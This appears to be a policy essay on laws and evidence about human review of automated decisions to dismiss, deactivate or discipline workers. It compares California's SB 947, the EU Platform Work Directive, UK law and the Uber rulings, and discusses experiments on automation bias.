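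Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 7, on 13 October 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of the successor bill, quotes his veto message at length. Newsom shared the concern that unregulated systems can harm workers, but he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" and said the bill failed to address actual misuse. He also defended customer ratings as a potentially valuable way to reward good employees. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, he objected too that SB 7 overlapped with new rules from California's privacy agency on notice, access and opt-outs.

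The complaint about notices has some merit, since a courier who gets separate documents about the rota tool, the route planner and the training app may not read the one about fraud flags. But SB 7 required notice for almost any system that played a part in managing people, while it required human review only when an employer relied primarily on software to discipline, dismiss or deactivate someone. The remark about innocuous tools concerned the notices. It is weak evidence against a broad trigger for reviewing dismissals, because a tool that helps to end someone's job is not innocuous.

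Others wanted the review duty narrowed. In *Veto Request* (2025), state senator Choi asked Newsom to reject the bill, complaining that it regulated low-risk uses and decisions in which a human was also involved. Exempting decisions that involve a human would bring back the problem with "solely", because even slight involvement would be enough to exempt a decision.

### What the 2026 bill narrowed

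SB 947 responded to the veto by narrowing its coverage. Summaries of the bill's successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers cut its coverage again after the committee's analysis in June.

| | SB 7 (vetoed 2025) | SB 947, June 2026 | SB 947 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | employees and independent contractors | employees and independent contractors | employees |
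| Decisions that need human review | discipline, termination, deactivation | discipline, termination, deactivation | discipline, termination |
| Notice to workers before use | yes | no | no |
| Notice to job applicants | yes | no | no |
| Customer ratings as main input | banned | allowed | allowed |
| Data the worker can request afterwards | copy of the last 12 months | copy of the last 12 months | description |

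By June the bill had dropped the notices before use and the limit on customer ratings, the provisions Newsom had singled out. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce still told the committee that the new bill "undoes many amendments taken in SB 7". The June version did add a ban on using predictions of a worker's behaviour for employment decisions. The enacted law has a much narrower ban, on predicting and punishing the exercise of legal rights. The Chamber opposed the bill to the end, citing compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

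The later cuts are harder to justify by the veto. The passages the committee quotes contain no objection to protecting independent contractors or reviewing deactivations. Choi's letter had criticised the inclusion of contractors, and Uber and Lyft were among the registered opponents of the June version, which still covered them. The word "deactivation" now appears in only one clause of the law, on the burden of proof, where it seems to be a leftover.

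As a result, the law does not protect contractors on delivery and ride-hailing apps, where software makes more of the decisions than in most workplaces. Without the notice to applicants, it also fails the test of whether people can find out that a vendor's score counted against them.

### A wording that combines the choices

A drafter can limit the burden on employers by restricting the list of decisions instead of weakening the trigger. A clause along these lines would do it:

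> This duty applies whenever software made or supported a decision to reject an applicant, to dismiss, suspend or deactivate a worker, to refuse payment for work done, or to impose an equivalent detriment, whether or not a person approved the decision.

The closing words of the clause prevent employers from avoiding it by having a person nominally make the decision. Because the clause says "software", it applies equally whether the fraud rule is a trained model or three lines of code that a manager wrote. It does not cover calendars and route planners unless someone uses them to support one of the listed decisions.

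"Equivalent detriment", a term the directive also uses, is meant to cover the courier whose account stays open but receives no orders. The term will cause disputes, but a numerical threshold would reduce them. The law could presume an equivalent detriment when the work offered to someone falls by more than half over four weeks, unless the employer shows another cause, such as a quiet season. It could also borrow SB 947's rule on proof and require an employer that denies using software in a decision to show how the decision was made.

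## Giving a reviewer real power to override

A law can require that a person decide whether to close a courier's account, but a manager who approves 300 closures in ten minutes could still meet that requirement. The law therefore also has to specify what a reviewer needs in order to reject the software's output, and require the employer to provide it.

### What a reviewer needs

- Authority to reverse the decision. A reviewer who can only forward doubts to another department has no power of override, however carefully they read the file.
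- Competence. The reviewer has to know what the software measures and how it goes wrong. Someone who doesn't know that phones lose their signal in tall buildings will take a missing arrival record for a missing delivery.
- The evidence behind the score. A fraud score of 93 out of 100 contains nothing a person can check. The location trace, the refund claims and the courier's own account do.
- Enough time to read that evidence and follow up what looks odd.
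- Protection from punishment for disagreeing. If a supervisor queries every rejection but never a confirmation, or pays a bonus for cases closed per hour, reviewers will soon confirm nearly everything.

Data protection regulators have asked for much of this for years. The EU's national authorities wrote in 2017 that a token review does not take a decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. In more detailed guidance from July 2025, the Dutch authority wrote that reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). During the earlier consultation on that guidance, the authority warned that time pressure or an unclear interface can affect the outcome, as PPC Land reports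 in *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*.

### The Uber and Ola judgments

Such guidance does not bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view on 4 April 2023 in three linked judgments on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud.

Uber argued that people had made these decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes software with dozens of rules that looked for signs of fraud, after which two members of a risk team took the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's information. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021 and found "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The court relied on Uber's explanation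 that the two employees investigated each signal and had to agree.

The appeal court disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court also had no examples or numbers of cases in which the risk team in Kraków had talked to a driver after a temporary block before deciding. The court found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation by Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, and Uber had infringed Article 22.

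Uber said that it had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The court found real human intervention plausible, so the driver lost on this point.

Both courts considered much the same procedure and differed mainly over how much Uber had to prove. The lower court accepted a description of the process, while the appeal court wanted signs that the process had affected these drivers. An employer that wants to rely on its reviewers should therefore record what they looked at and how often they rejected a flag. The judgment is less helpful on how much review is enough. An interview shows that someone spoke to the driver, but an interviewer with a script and no power to stop the deactivation would add very little.

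The Ola judgment mostly concerned drivers' access to their data. Ola kept fraud probability scores and earnings profiles on its drivers and used them in automated decisions about work and pay. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (2023) reports that the court rejected the platforms' argument that disclosure would undermine their security and expose trade secrets. In 2021, the lower court had ordered Ola to explain the logic of one fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. A driver who can see the data behind a score can show the reviewer which entry is wrong.

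### The Platform Work Directive, clause by clause

The GDPR leaves courts to work out what a reviewer needs, while the European Union's Platform Work Directive sets out several of the requirements. National governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive's rules into their own law.

The first sentence of Article 10(2) requires platforms to have "sufficient human resources" to effectively oversee and evaluate how individual decisions affect workers. This is the closest the article comes to a rule about time. It sets no ratio of staff to cases, but an inspector could argue that a team too small to read the files is not sufficient for effective oversight.

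The second sentence requires these staff to have the competence, training and authority they need for their function, "including for overriding automated decisions". An employee who may only comment on the software's output does not qualify. Because the sentence lists training as well as competence, even an experienced manager must be taught how the particular system works.

The third protects the staff from dismissal "or its equivalent", disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment when they exercise their function. "Other adverse treatment" seems broad enough to cover a lost bonus or a move to night shifts. "Its equivalent" would presumably protect reviewers who work as contractors and so cannot formally be dismissed.

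Article 10(5) of the EU Platform Work Directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision of equivalent detriment. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for consent or contractual necessity, so a platform cannot avoid the requirement through its terms of service.

Article 10(5) also covers suspensions, which Uber and the Dutch regulator are still disputing under the GDPR. In August 2026 the regulator fined Uber €824.99 million over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily closed accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and closed some permanently when ratings stayed low. The regulator's deputy chair said such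 decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed. It says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*. The length of a suspension would not matter under Article 10(5).

Platforms can fairly object that the paragraph has no exception for emergencies. If someone steals a courier's login at three in the morning, the firm will want to lock the account at once. But 300 flags a month is only about ten a day, so a firm the size of the hypothetical one could keep a person on call.

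A more serious problem is that the two paragraphs may cover different people. Article 10(2) requires training and protection for staff in charge of "oversight and evaluation", which includes studying the system's effects at least every two years. Article 10(5) requires only that "a human being" take the decision. On a literal reading, a platform could employ a well-trained, well-protected team to study samples of decisions and a temporary worker with none of those guarantees to press "confirm". A court might reject that reading, since someone with no authority to refuse has hardly taken a decision. National lawmakers can settle the matter by extending all the requirements of Article 10(2) to whoever decides under Article 10(5).

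### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

In Britain the quality of the review determines which rules apply. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 from 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". That wording comes from *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the parallel provision for law enforcement, but the same test applies to employers. "In the taking of" suggests that someone who only hears complaints afterwards does not count. The Act also requires anyone applying the test to consider how far profiling produced the decision.

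The Act allows solely automated decisions, except for some that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the regulator's description of the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British employer can therefore provide a real reviewer before the decision, or let the software decide and then give the worker information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome.

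It seems common in hiring for employers to pass off a token review as a meaningful one. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, examined recruitment and found that many organisations claimed to review decisions but did so inconsistently or superficially. Applicants did not know that software was in effect making decisions about them.

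Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises employers that human involvement must be active and genuine to comply. It explains that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Employers still have to judge how much time and evidence a genuine review requires.

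The regulator's detailed guidance on automated decisions was not final as of mid-November 2026. The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as a consultation draft on 31 March. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Hogan Lovells (2026) expected a final version in the summer. The new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, and its 13 November report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance as forthcoming.

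British employers currently have only a draft and the word "meaningful" to guide them. A statutory code of practice is to follow, and it will carry more weight because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The regulator was collecting evidence for the code until 20 November, as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

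### California's SB 947

California's SB 947 is more specific about what the reviewer must do. LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) shows that legislators amended the bill repeatedly, the last time on 21 August 2026, so summaries of it may not match the final law. Even the summary that GovBuddy prints above the enacted text mentions a rule on workers' consent that the text does not contain. The discussion below therefore relies on the enacted version, Chapter 859 of the Statutes of 2026.

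Besides banning sole reliance on software, the law requires a person to corroborate any dismissal or disciplinary measure that rests primarily on the software's output. That person may use supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. But the person may also use the data "collected or used to produce" the output.

This option undermines the duty. Suppose the invented firm's couriers were employees in California. A reviewer checking the tower-block flag opens the location record that triggered it, sees no arrival and reports that the evidence supports the flag. The reviewer has complied with the law by checking only the faulty record. An earlier version required "independent corroboration", according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*, and the word "independent" would have ruled this out.

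SB 947 is stronger than the directive when corroboration fails. If the employer cannot corroborate the software's output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it for the decision. A senior manager therefore cannot lawfully dismiss an employee based on an output that the reviewer has rejected, although the employer may still dismiss the employee on other evidence. The directive gives staff the authority to override, but Article 10 does not make each reviewer's finding binding in this way.

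An employer that relied primarily on the software must also give the employee a written notice along with the decision. The notice has to be a separate document in plain language, and in the language the employer normally uses with its staff. It must state that

- the employer relied primarily on an automated decision system,
- a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output,
- the employee can contact a named source of further information and ask for a description of the data used, and
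- the employer may not retaliate against the employee for using these rights.

The notice does not have to include the reasons or evidence for the decision. The employee can request a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data, but the contact person has no duty to reconsider the case. Still, the employer must say in writing that a person corroborated the output, and may have to prove this if the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor takes up the case.

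SB 947 does not apply to workers whose collective agreement explicitly and unambiguously waives it, sets out pay and working conditions, and provides "protection from algorithmic management". The law does not define that protection. A strong union could use the exemption to obtain better terms, such as a minimum review time and a union representative at the interview, while a weak one might accept a single vague paragraph. Local ordinances remain in force if they protect employees at least as well as the state law, and legislators could have set the same condition for collective agreements. The law also exempts systems that employers need in order to comply with federal rules or contracts in aviation, defence and space.

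State senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill to ensure that businesses "do not rely entirely on robo bosses", according to his office. The enacted text ensures this for employees, but it leaves the quality of the human involvement largely to the employer.

| What the reviewer needs | Platform Work Directive, Article 10(2) | California SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to reverse | Yes, including overriding automated decisions | Employer may not use an output the reviewer rejects |
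| Competence | Competence and training | No rule |
| Evidence behind the score | No rule | Yes, but the system's own data is enough |
| Time | "Sufficient human resources" | No rule |
| Protection from punishment | Yes | No express rule for reviewers |

The law's general ban on retaliation might give a Californian reviewer some protection, since it covers employees who assist the law's enforcement "in any manner". It is uncertain whether refusing to corroborate a score would count as assisting.

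### 200 hours or 15

Neither law sets a minimum time for a review, yet time can decide whether the reviewer's other powers are of any use. A proper review at the invented firm might go like this:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the flag and the rule that produced it | 3 |
| Open the location trace, delivery photographs and refund claims | 7 |
| Compare other couriers' deliveries to the same address | 10 |
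| Contact the courier and consider the answer | 15 |
| Decide and write down the reasons | 5 |
| Total | 40 |

The software flags 300 accounts a month, so the firm needs

300 × 40 minutes = 12,000 minutes = 200 hours a month

which is more than one full-time job. If it allows three minutes per case, it needs

300 × 3 minutes = 900 minutes = 15 hours a month

or about two working days.

In three minutes, the reviewer of the tower-block case can read that the phone never arrived and that two customers claimed refunds. Both facts fit fraud. The explanation appears only at the third step, which shows that other couriers' phones also vanish at that address. With only three minutes, even a reviewer with full authority, good training and complete protection from punishment would confirm the flag in good faith. Forty minutes is enough time to find the error, but experiments are needed to establish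 how often reviewers do.

Some reviewers get much less than three minutes. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a researcher told Canadian parliamentarians that someone may look over an automated decision for three to five seconds so that the organisation can call it human. The researcher called this "quasi-automation".

The obvious remedy is a legal minimum number of minutes, but it would work badly. Some cases really are quick, and a reviewer can leave a file open on the screen while doing something else. Letting the software sort flags into easy and hard ones would not help much either, because the tower-block flag would look easy. A law could instead specify the work and make the employer staff for it:

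The reviewer must be free to reject the software's output without anyone's approval. The reviewer must examine the records behind the output and at least one relevant source that the software did not use, and must write down the reasons for the decision. The employer must provide enough trained staff to do this in every case and must not penalise them for rejecting outputs.

Requiring the reviewer to consult a source that the software did not use closes the gap in SB 947. The easiest such source is usually the worker, whom the reviewer would have to contact without waiting for a complaint.

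An employer could still hire too few reviewers and let cases pile up. With 15 hours a month and 40 minutes per case, the invented firm could complete 22 reviews and would leave 278 couriers waiting. If their accounts stay closed in the meantime, the couriers bear the whole burden of the backlog. Keeping every account open until its review is finished would shift that burden to the firm, but it would also let the 270 couriers correctly flagged for fraud keep working.

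A compromise is to let a person suspend an account after a quick look when waiting would be dangerous, but to end the suspension after, say, seven days unless a reviewer has completed a full examination. If the firm suspended all 300 couriers and paid for only 15 hours of review, it would have to reopen 278 accounts a month. About 250 of those would belong to couriers who had done what the software flagged them for.

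## Testing whether human reviewers correct errors

A reviewer with forty minutes, good training and full authority can still get the tower-block case wrong. They may notice that other couriers' phones vanish at the same address and confirm the flag anyway, because the fraud score is 93 out of 100. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence goes against it. People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct output. Researchers call a general reluctance to follow software "algorithm aversion". A useful experiment therefore measures how many of the software's errors people catch and how many of its correct outputs they overturn.

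### The two-error sum

Suppose the invented firm's reviewers catch half of the 30 wrong flags each month but also release a tenth of the 270 couriers whom the software flagged correctly. The monthly result is

wrongful deactivations that remain: 30 × (1 − 0.5) = 15

justified flags that reviewers drop: 270 × 0.1 = 27

The review halves the number of innocent couriers who lose their accounts, but it raises the firm's total mistakes from 30 to 42 a month. Correct flags outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so mistakenly overturning even a small share of them adds more mistakes than the review removes.

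| Reviewers who… | Wrong flags caught | Right flags released | Wrongful deactivations left | Justified flags dropped | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve everything | 0% | 0% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| release one flag in ten at random | 10% | 10% | 27 | 27 | 54 |
| catch half (the example above) | 50% | 10% | 15 | 27 | 42 |
| catch most by releasing freely | 80% | 30% | 6 | 81 | 87 |
| catch nearly all | 90% | 10% | 3 | 27 | 30 |
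| catch most and release few others | 80% | 5% | 6 | 14 | 20 |

If c is the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch and r the share of right flags they release, review lowers the total number of mistakes only when 30c is greater than 270r, or

c > 9r

Reviewers who catch half of the wrong flags would have to release fewer than 5.6% of the right ones.

The two mistakes are not equally bad, although the total counts them equally. A wrongful deactivation takes away an innocent person's income, whereas a dropped flag lets someone who broke a rule keep working. If the first is w times as bad as the second, review does more good than harm when w is greater than 9r/c, which is 1.8 in the example. W should easily exceed 1.8 when the flag concerns a disputed refund. It may not when the flag concerns an assault on a customer, because letting an attacker keep working could do as much harm as a wrongful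 deactivation.

The more accurate the software is, the higher w must be to justify human review. If only three of the 300 flags were wrong, the same reviewers would leave one or two wrongful deactivations in place and drop about 30 justified flags, so w would have to be about 20.

The number of overrides measures the quality of review no better than the approval rate does. The reviewers in the example reject 42 flags a month, and 15 of those flags are wrong. Reviewers who rejected 42 flags at random would record the same number of overrides but catch only about four wrong flags.

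### Professionals with discriminatory advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals correct a biased system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

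The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. One group decided without AI. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

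Despite the warning, they followed the advice as often as the group with the fair AI. Professionals who worked without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality.

The professionals often went against the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The findings are compatible, because advice that pulls every choice slightly in the same direction changes the overall result even if people ignore it most of the time.

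The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". The experiment supports this for reviewers who have no specific reason to look for discrimination. Participants earned money for choosing good performers, and the generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85%). In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override. The experiment did not test people whose job was to catch discrimination, who might have done better.

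### Volunteers with biased advice on résumés

Automation bias appears more clearly in an American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people from an online panel to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two either Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so picking three usually meant favouring one group. Participants received no advice in the first round. In later rounds, they saw recommendations that the researchers had designed to be balanced, moderately biased or completely biased.

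| Advice for high-status jobs | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 49% |
| balanced | 50% | 49% |
| moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| completely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| completely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants almost exactly copied the moderate bias, which the researchers had based on real language models, but departed a little from the complete bias. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) takes this as a sign that people may notice severe bias but not strongly enough to cancel it. Inattention could also explain part of the departure. In 15% of the original rounds, participants picked the unsuitable candidate, whom the AI never recommended, and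 the researchers discarded those rounds.

Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor followed them. They were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI always recommended non-White candidates.

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that requiring a human in the loop is not enough to deal with this. The argument is convincing for this kind of bias because no single choice in the experiment was a mistake. The candidates were equally good, so a participant who took the AI's three names had picked three suitable people. The discrimination became visible only when the researchers added up 1,526 rounds. Reading each file more carefully would not reveal it, so an employer who wants to find it needs someone to examine the totals.

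It is less convincing for a flag like the tower-block courier's, which is wrong whatever happens in the other 299 cases. This experiment gave participants no false statements to find.

### Scores with a right answer

An experiment on grading is closer to the courier's case and to performance reviews. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark, which they attributed to either a person or an AI. According to the website Silicon Canals, 1,339 serving teachers in Greece took part and the proposed mark was always five. Some teachers saw work with four of five answers right, which deserved an eight, while others saw work with one right, which deserved a two.

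Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that teachers were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh mark when they believed an AI had given it, even though the mark was in their own subject and they had everything they needed to correct it. A courier with an undeserved low rating is in the same position as the student who deserved an eight but received a lower mark.

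*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, cites an earlier experiment by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux in which recruiters showed the reverse preference, trusting recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. Automation bias and algorithm aversion are not fixed human traits, so lawmakers cannot assume that reviewers in a given job will lean one way.

Neither experiment gives the two rates needed for the sum. An October 2026 experiment on face recognition gives both, although its task was different. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of faces each. In nine pairs, a commercial algorithm had wrongly matched two different people. In each of the other three, both faces belonged to the same person.

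Volunteers caught more than 91% of the wrong matches when the algorithm ran at a low security setting, and 79% at the strictest setting tested. They also rejected a third of the correct matches. If the invented firm's reviewers had the rates measured at the strictest setting, the result would be

30 × 0.21 ≈ 6 wrongful deactivations left

270 × 0.33 ≈ 89 justified flags dropped

These rates illustrate the trade-off, but they can't be used to predict how well reviewers of fraud flags would do. Edakoth and colleagues chose the most deceptive pairs, which made errors harder to catch. Wrong matches outnumbered right ones three to one, which may also have made the volunteers too ready to answer "different people". The volunteers never saw the algorithm's decision, so automation bias could not affect them.

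The drop from 91% to 79% matters for any employer that relies on a reviewer to catch what good software misses. A stricter setting produces fewer wrong matches, but the pairs it still wrongly matches also look more alike to people. Because human and machine errors overlap, an employer cannot multiply the two error rates to estimate how many errors will get through. At the strictest setting, reviewers missed nearly twice as many errors from some algorithms as from others of similar accuracy, so an employer could ask vendors how often people catch their system's mistakes, as well as how often the system makes them.

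### When managers overrule a hiring test

Laboratory tasks take minutes and have no lasting consequences. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, instead studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

New hires stayed about 25% longer once a site had adopted the test, so the test contained useful information. Length of stay mattered to the firms because half of all completed jobs had ended within 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training.

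Hoffman and colleagues then counted how often 445 managers went against the test. They counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one did. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants apply for four jobs, and the manager hires two of each. Each yellow hire passed over three green applicants, which makes six exceptions. The maximum is 20, which the manager would have reached by hiring four yellow applicants and no green ones, so the exception rate is 6/20, or 30%. The average exception rate in the data was 22%.

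The researchers used a simple model to interpret these rates. A manager values a candidate at

(1 − k) × a + k × b

where a is the candidate's worth to the firm, b is whatever else the manager likes about them, and k is the manager's bias. A manager with no bias goes against the test only when an interview or résumé reveals something useful, so frequent exceptions should go with better hires. If they go with worse hires, bias or mistaken judgement must be at work.

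Exceptions went with worse hires. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people they hired stayed 6–7% less time. When a manager hired a red applicant as an exception, greens passed over that month and hired later by the same manager stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4% longer than those yellows, and that difference was statistically uncertain. Managers did not seem to be giving up longer stays for faster work either, because output per hour, where firms recorded it, was no better among hires of managers who made many exceptions.

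The data's main weakness is that they include hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely. They also caution that managers' knowledge may be more useful when hiring for skilled jobs or jobs that involve teamwork.

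*Discretion in Hiring* is good evidence against giving managers an unlimited right to prefer their own impression of a candidate, but much weaker evidence about correcting factual errors. Suppose the test provider had stored one applicant's answers under another's name, and a manager noticed the mistake and hired the applicant wrongly rated red. That hire would appear in the data as an exception, as would one made because the manager enjoyed the interview. Managers did not have to give reasons, so nobody can tell the two kinds of exception apart.

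The decisions also differ because a hiring test predicts how long an applicant will stay, and no record can disprove that prediction on the day of the decision. A dispute over whether a courier delivered a parcel is about a past event, which a photograph may settle. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, likewise warns that such field studies do not show that less human discretion is always better.

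This supports a legal standard that requires reviewers to base an override on something checkable, such as a wrong record, missing evidence or a rule that does not fit the case. That would limit the kind of exception that made hiring worse.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, court rulings and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them rely on people to catch algorithms' mistakes, which people mostly cannot do, and that the policies therefore do harm by giving flawed systems a false appearance of safety.

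To support the claim about ability, Green cites police in London who judged face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people the algorithm would release, and their departures are harsher for Black defendants than for white ones with the same score. Explaining a score can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Green also points out that organisations adopt software because it outperforms their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it.

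The newer experiments support much of this. The résumé screeners copied biased advice, and teachers let harsh marks from an AI stand more often. But people catch some errors. The untrained volunteers spotted most of the false face matches, and Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His point about outperformance is also strongest for forecasts. A dispatcher can know that phones lose their signal in a certain building without being better than the software at predicting fraud.

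*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. This weakens confident claims that human reviewers correct errors, as well as confident claims that they don't. A reviewer at work may be more careful than a paid study participant because someone's job depends on the answer, or less careful because it is the two-hundredth file that week.

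Green supports the claim about false safety with cases rather than measurements. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a wrong face recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a criminal risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score that must not change any sentence has no purpose.

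These cases show that institutions do use human oversight as an excuse, but not how often, or that flawed systems would have disappeared without it. How far an employer can use a reviewer to avoid responsibility also depends on the law's design. If the law stops protecting workers once a person has been involved, having a reviewer directly benefits the employer. But a reviewer's approval does not relieve the employer of its duties under a law that still requires it to explain the decision, answer an appeal and compensate the worker.

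Green proposes keeping human oversight but requiring a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, present evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before it starts. Private employers have no voters to approve their plans, but a law could still require them to produce the evidence. Green's argument is a strong objection to a standard that only requires a human reviewer, but a weaker one if the standard also makes employers test their reviewers and fix the software when the results are poor.

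### What helps reviewers find errors

The most promising way to help reviewers is to give them evidence that the software did not have. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, but improved when they received contextual information that the AI lacked. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. Someone reviewing a courier's case could make the second mistake by counting the missing arrival record and the high fraud score as separate evidence, although the score is based on that record. A photograph of the parcel at the door would be independent evidence.

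How a firm presents the existing evidence can also matter. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for people who check debt cases in which the defendant never responded. For each legal requirement, the tool pointed to the relevant passage in the court papers, which gave reviewers something to check that a bare score would not. Reviewers who used it were 6% more accurate and took over 25% less time.

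Asking reviewers for an independent judgement first also seems to help. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, cites experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. The invented firm could hide the fraud score until the reviewer had read the file and recorded a provisional answer. The reviewer would still be influenced by knowing that only flagged couriers appear in the queue. Mixing in some files from couriers the software never flagged would reduce that influence.

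Training has a poorer record. Green reports that it can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. In the résumé experiment, some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, of the kind that employers use in bias training. They chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype up to 13% more often, but no direct comparison between the groups was statistically significant. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a training module based on the grading experiment, lists a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short course in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance. These studies tested general lessons about bias or AI and did not test teaching reviewers how a particular system fails, for instance that its location data is unreliable near tall buildings.

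Choosing the right reviewers may improve error correction more than giving reviewers a short course. The same module reports that in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants judged AI suggestions, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. But if a firm hired only sceptics, they could also dismiss more justified flags.

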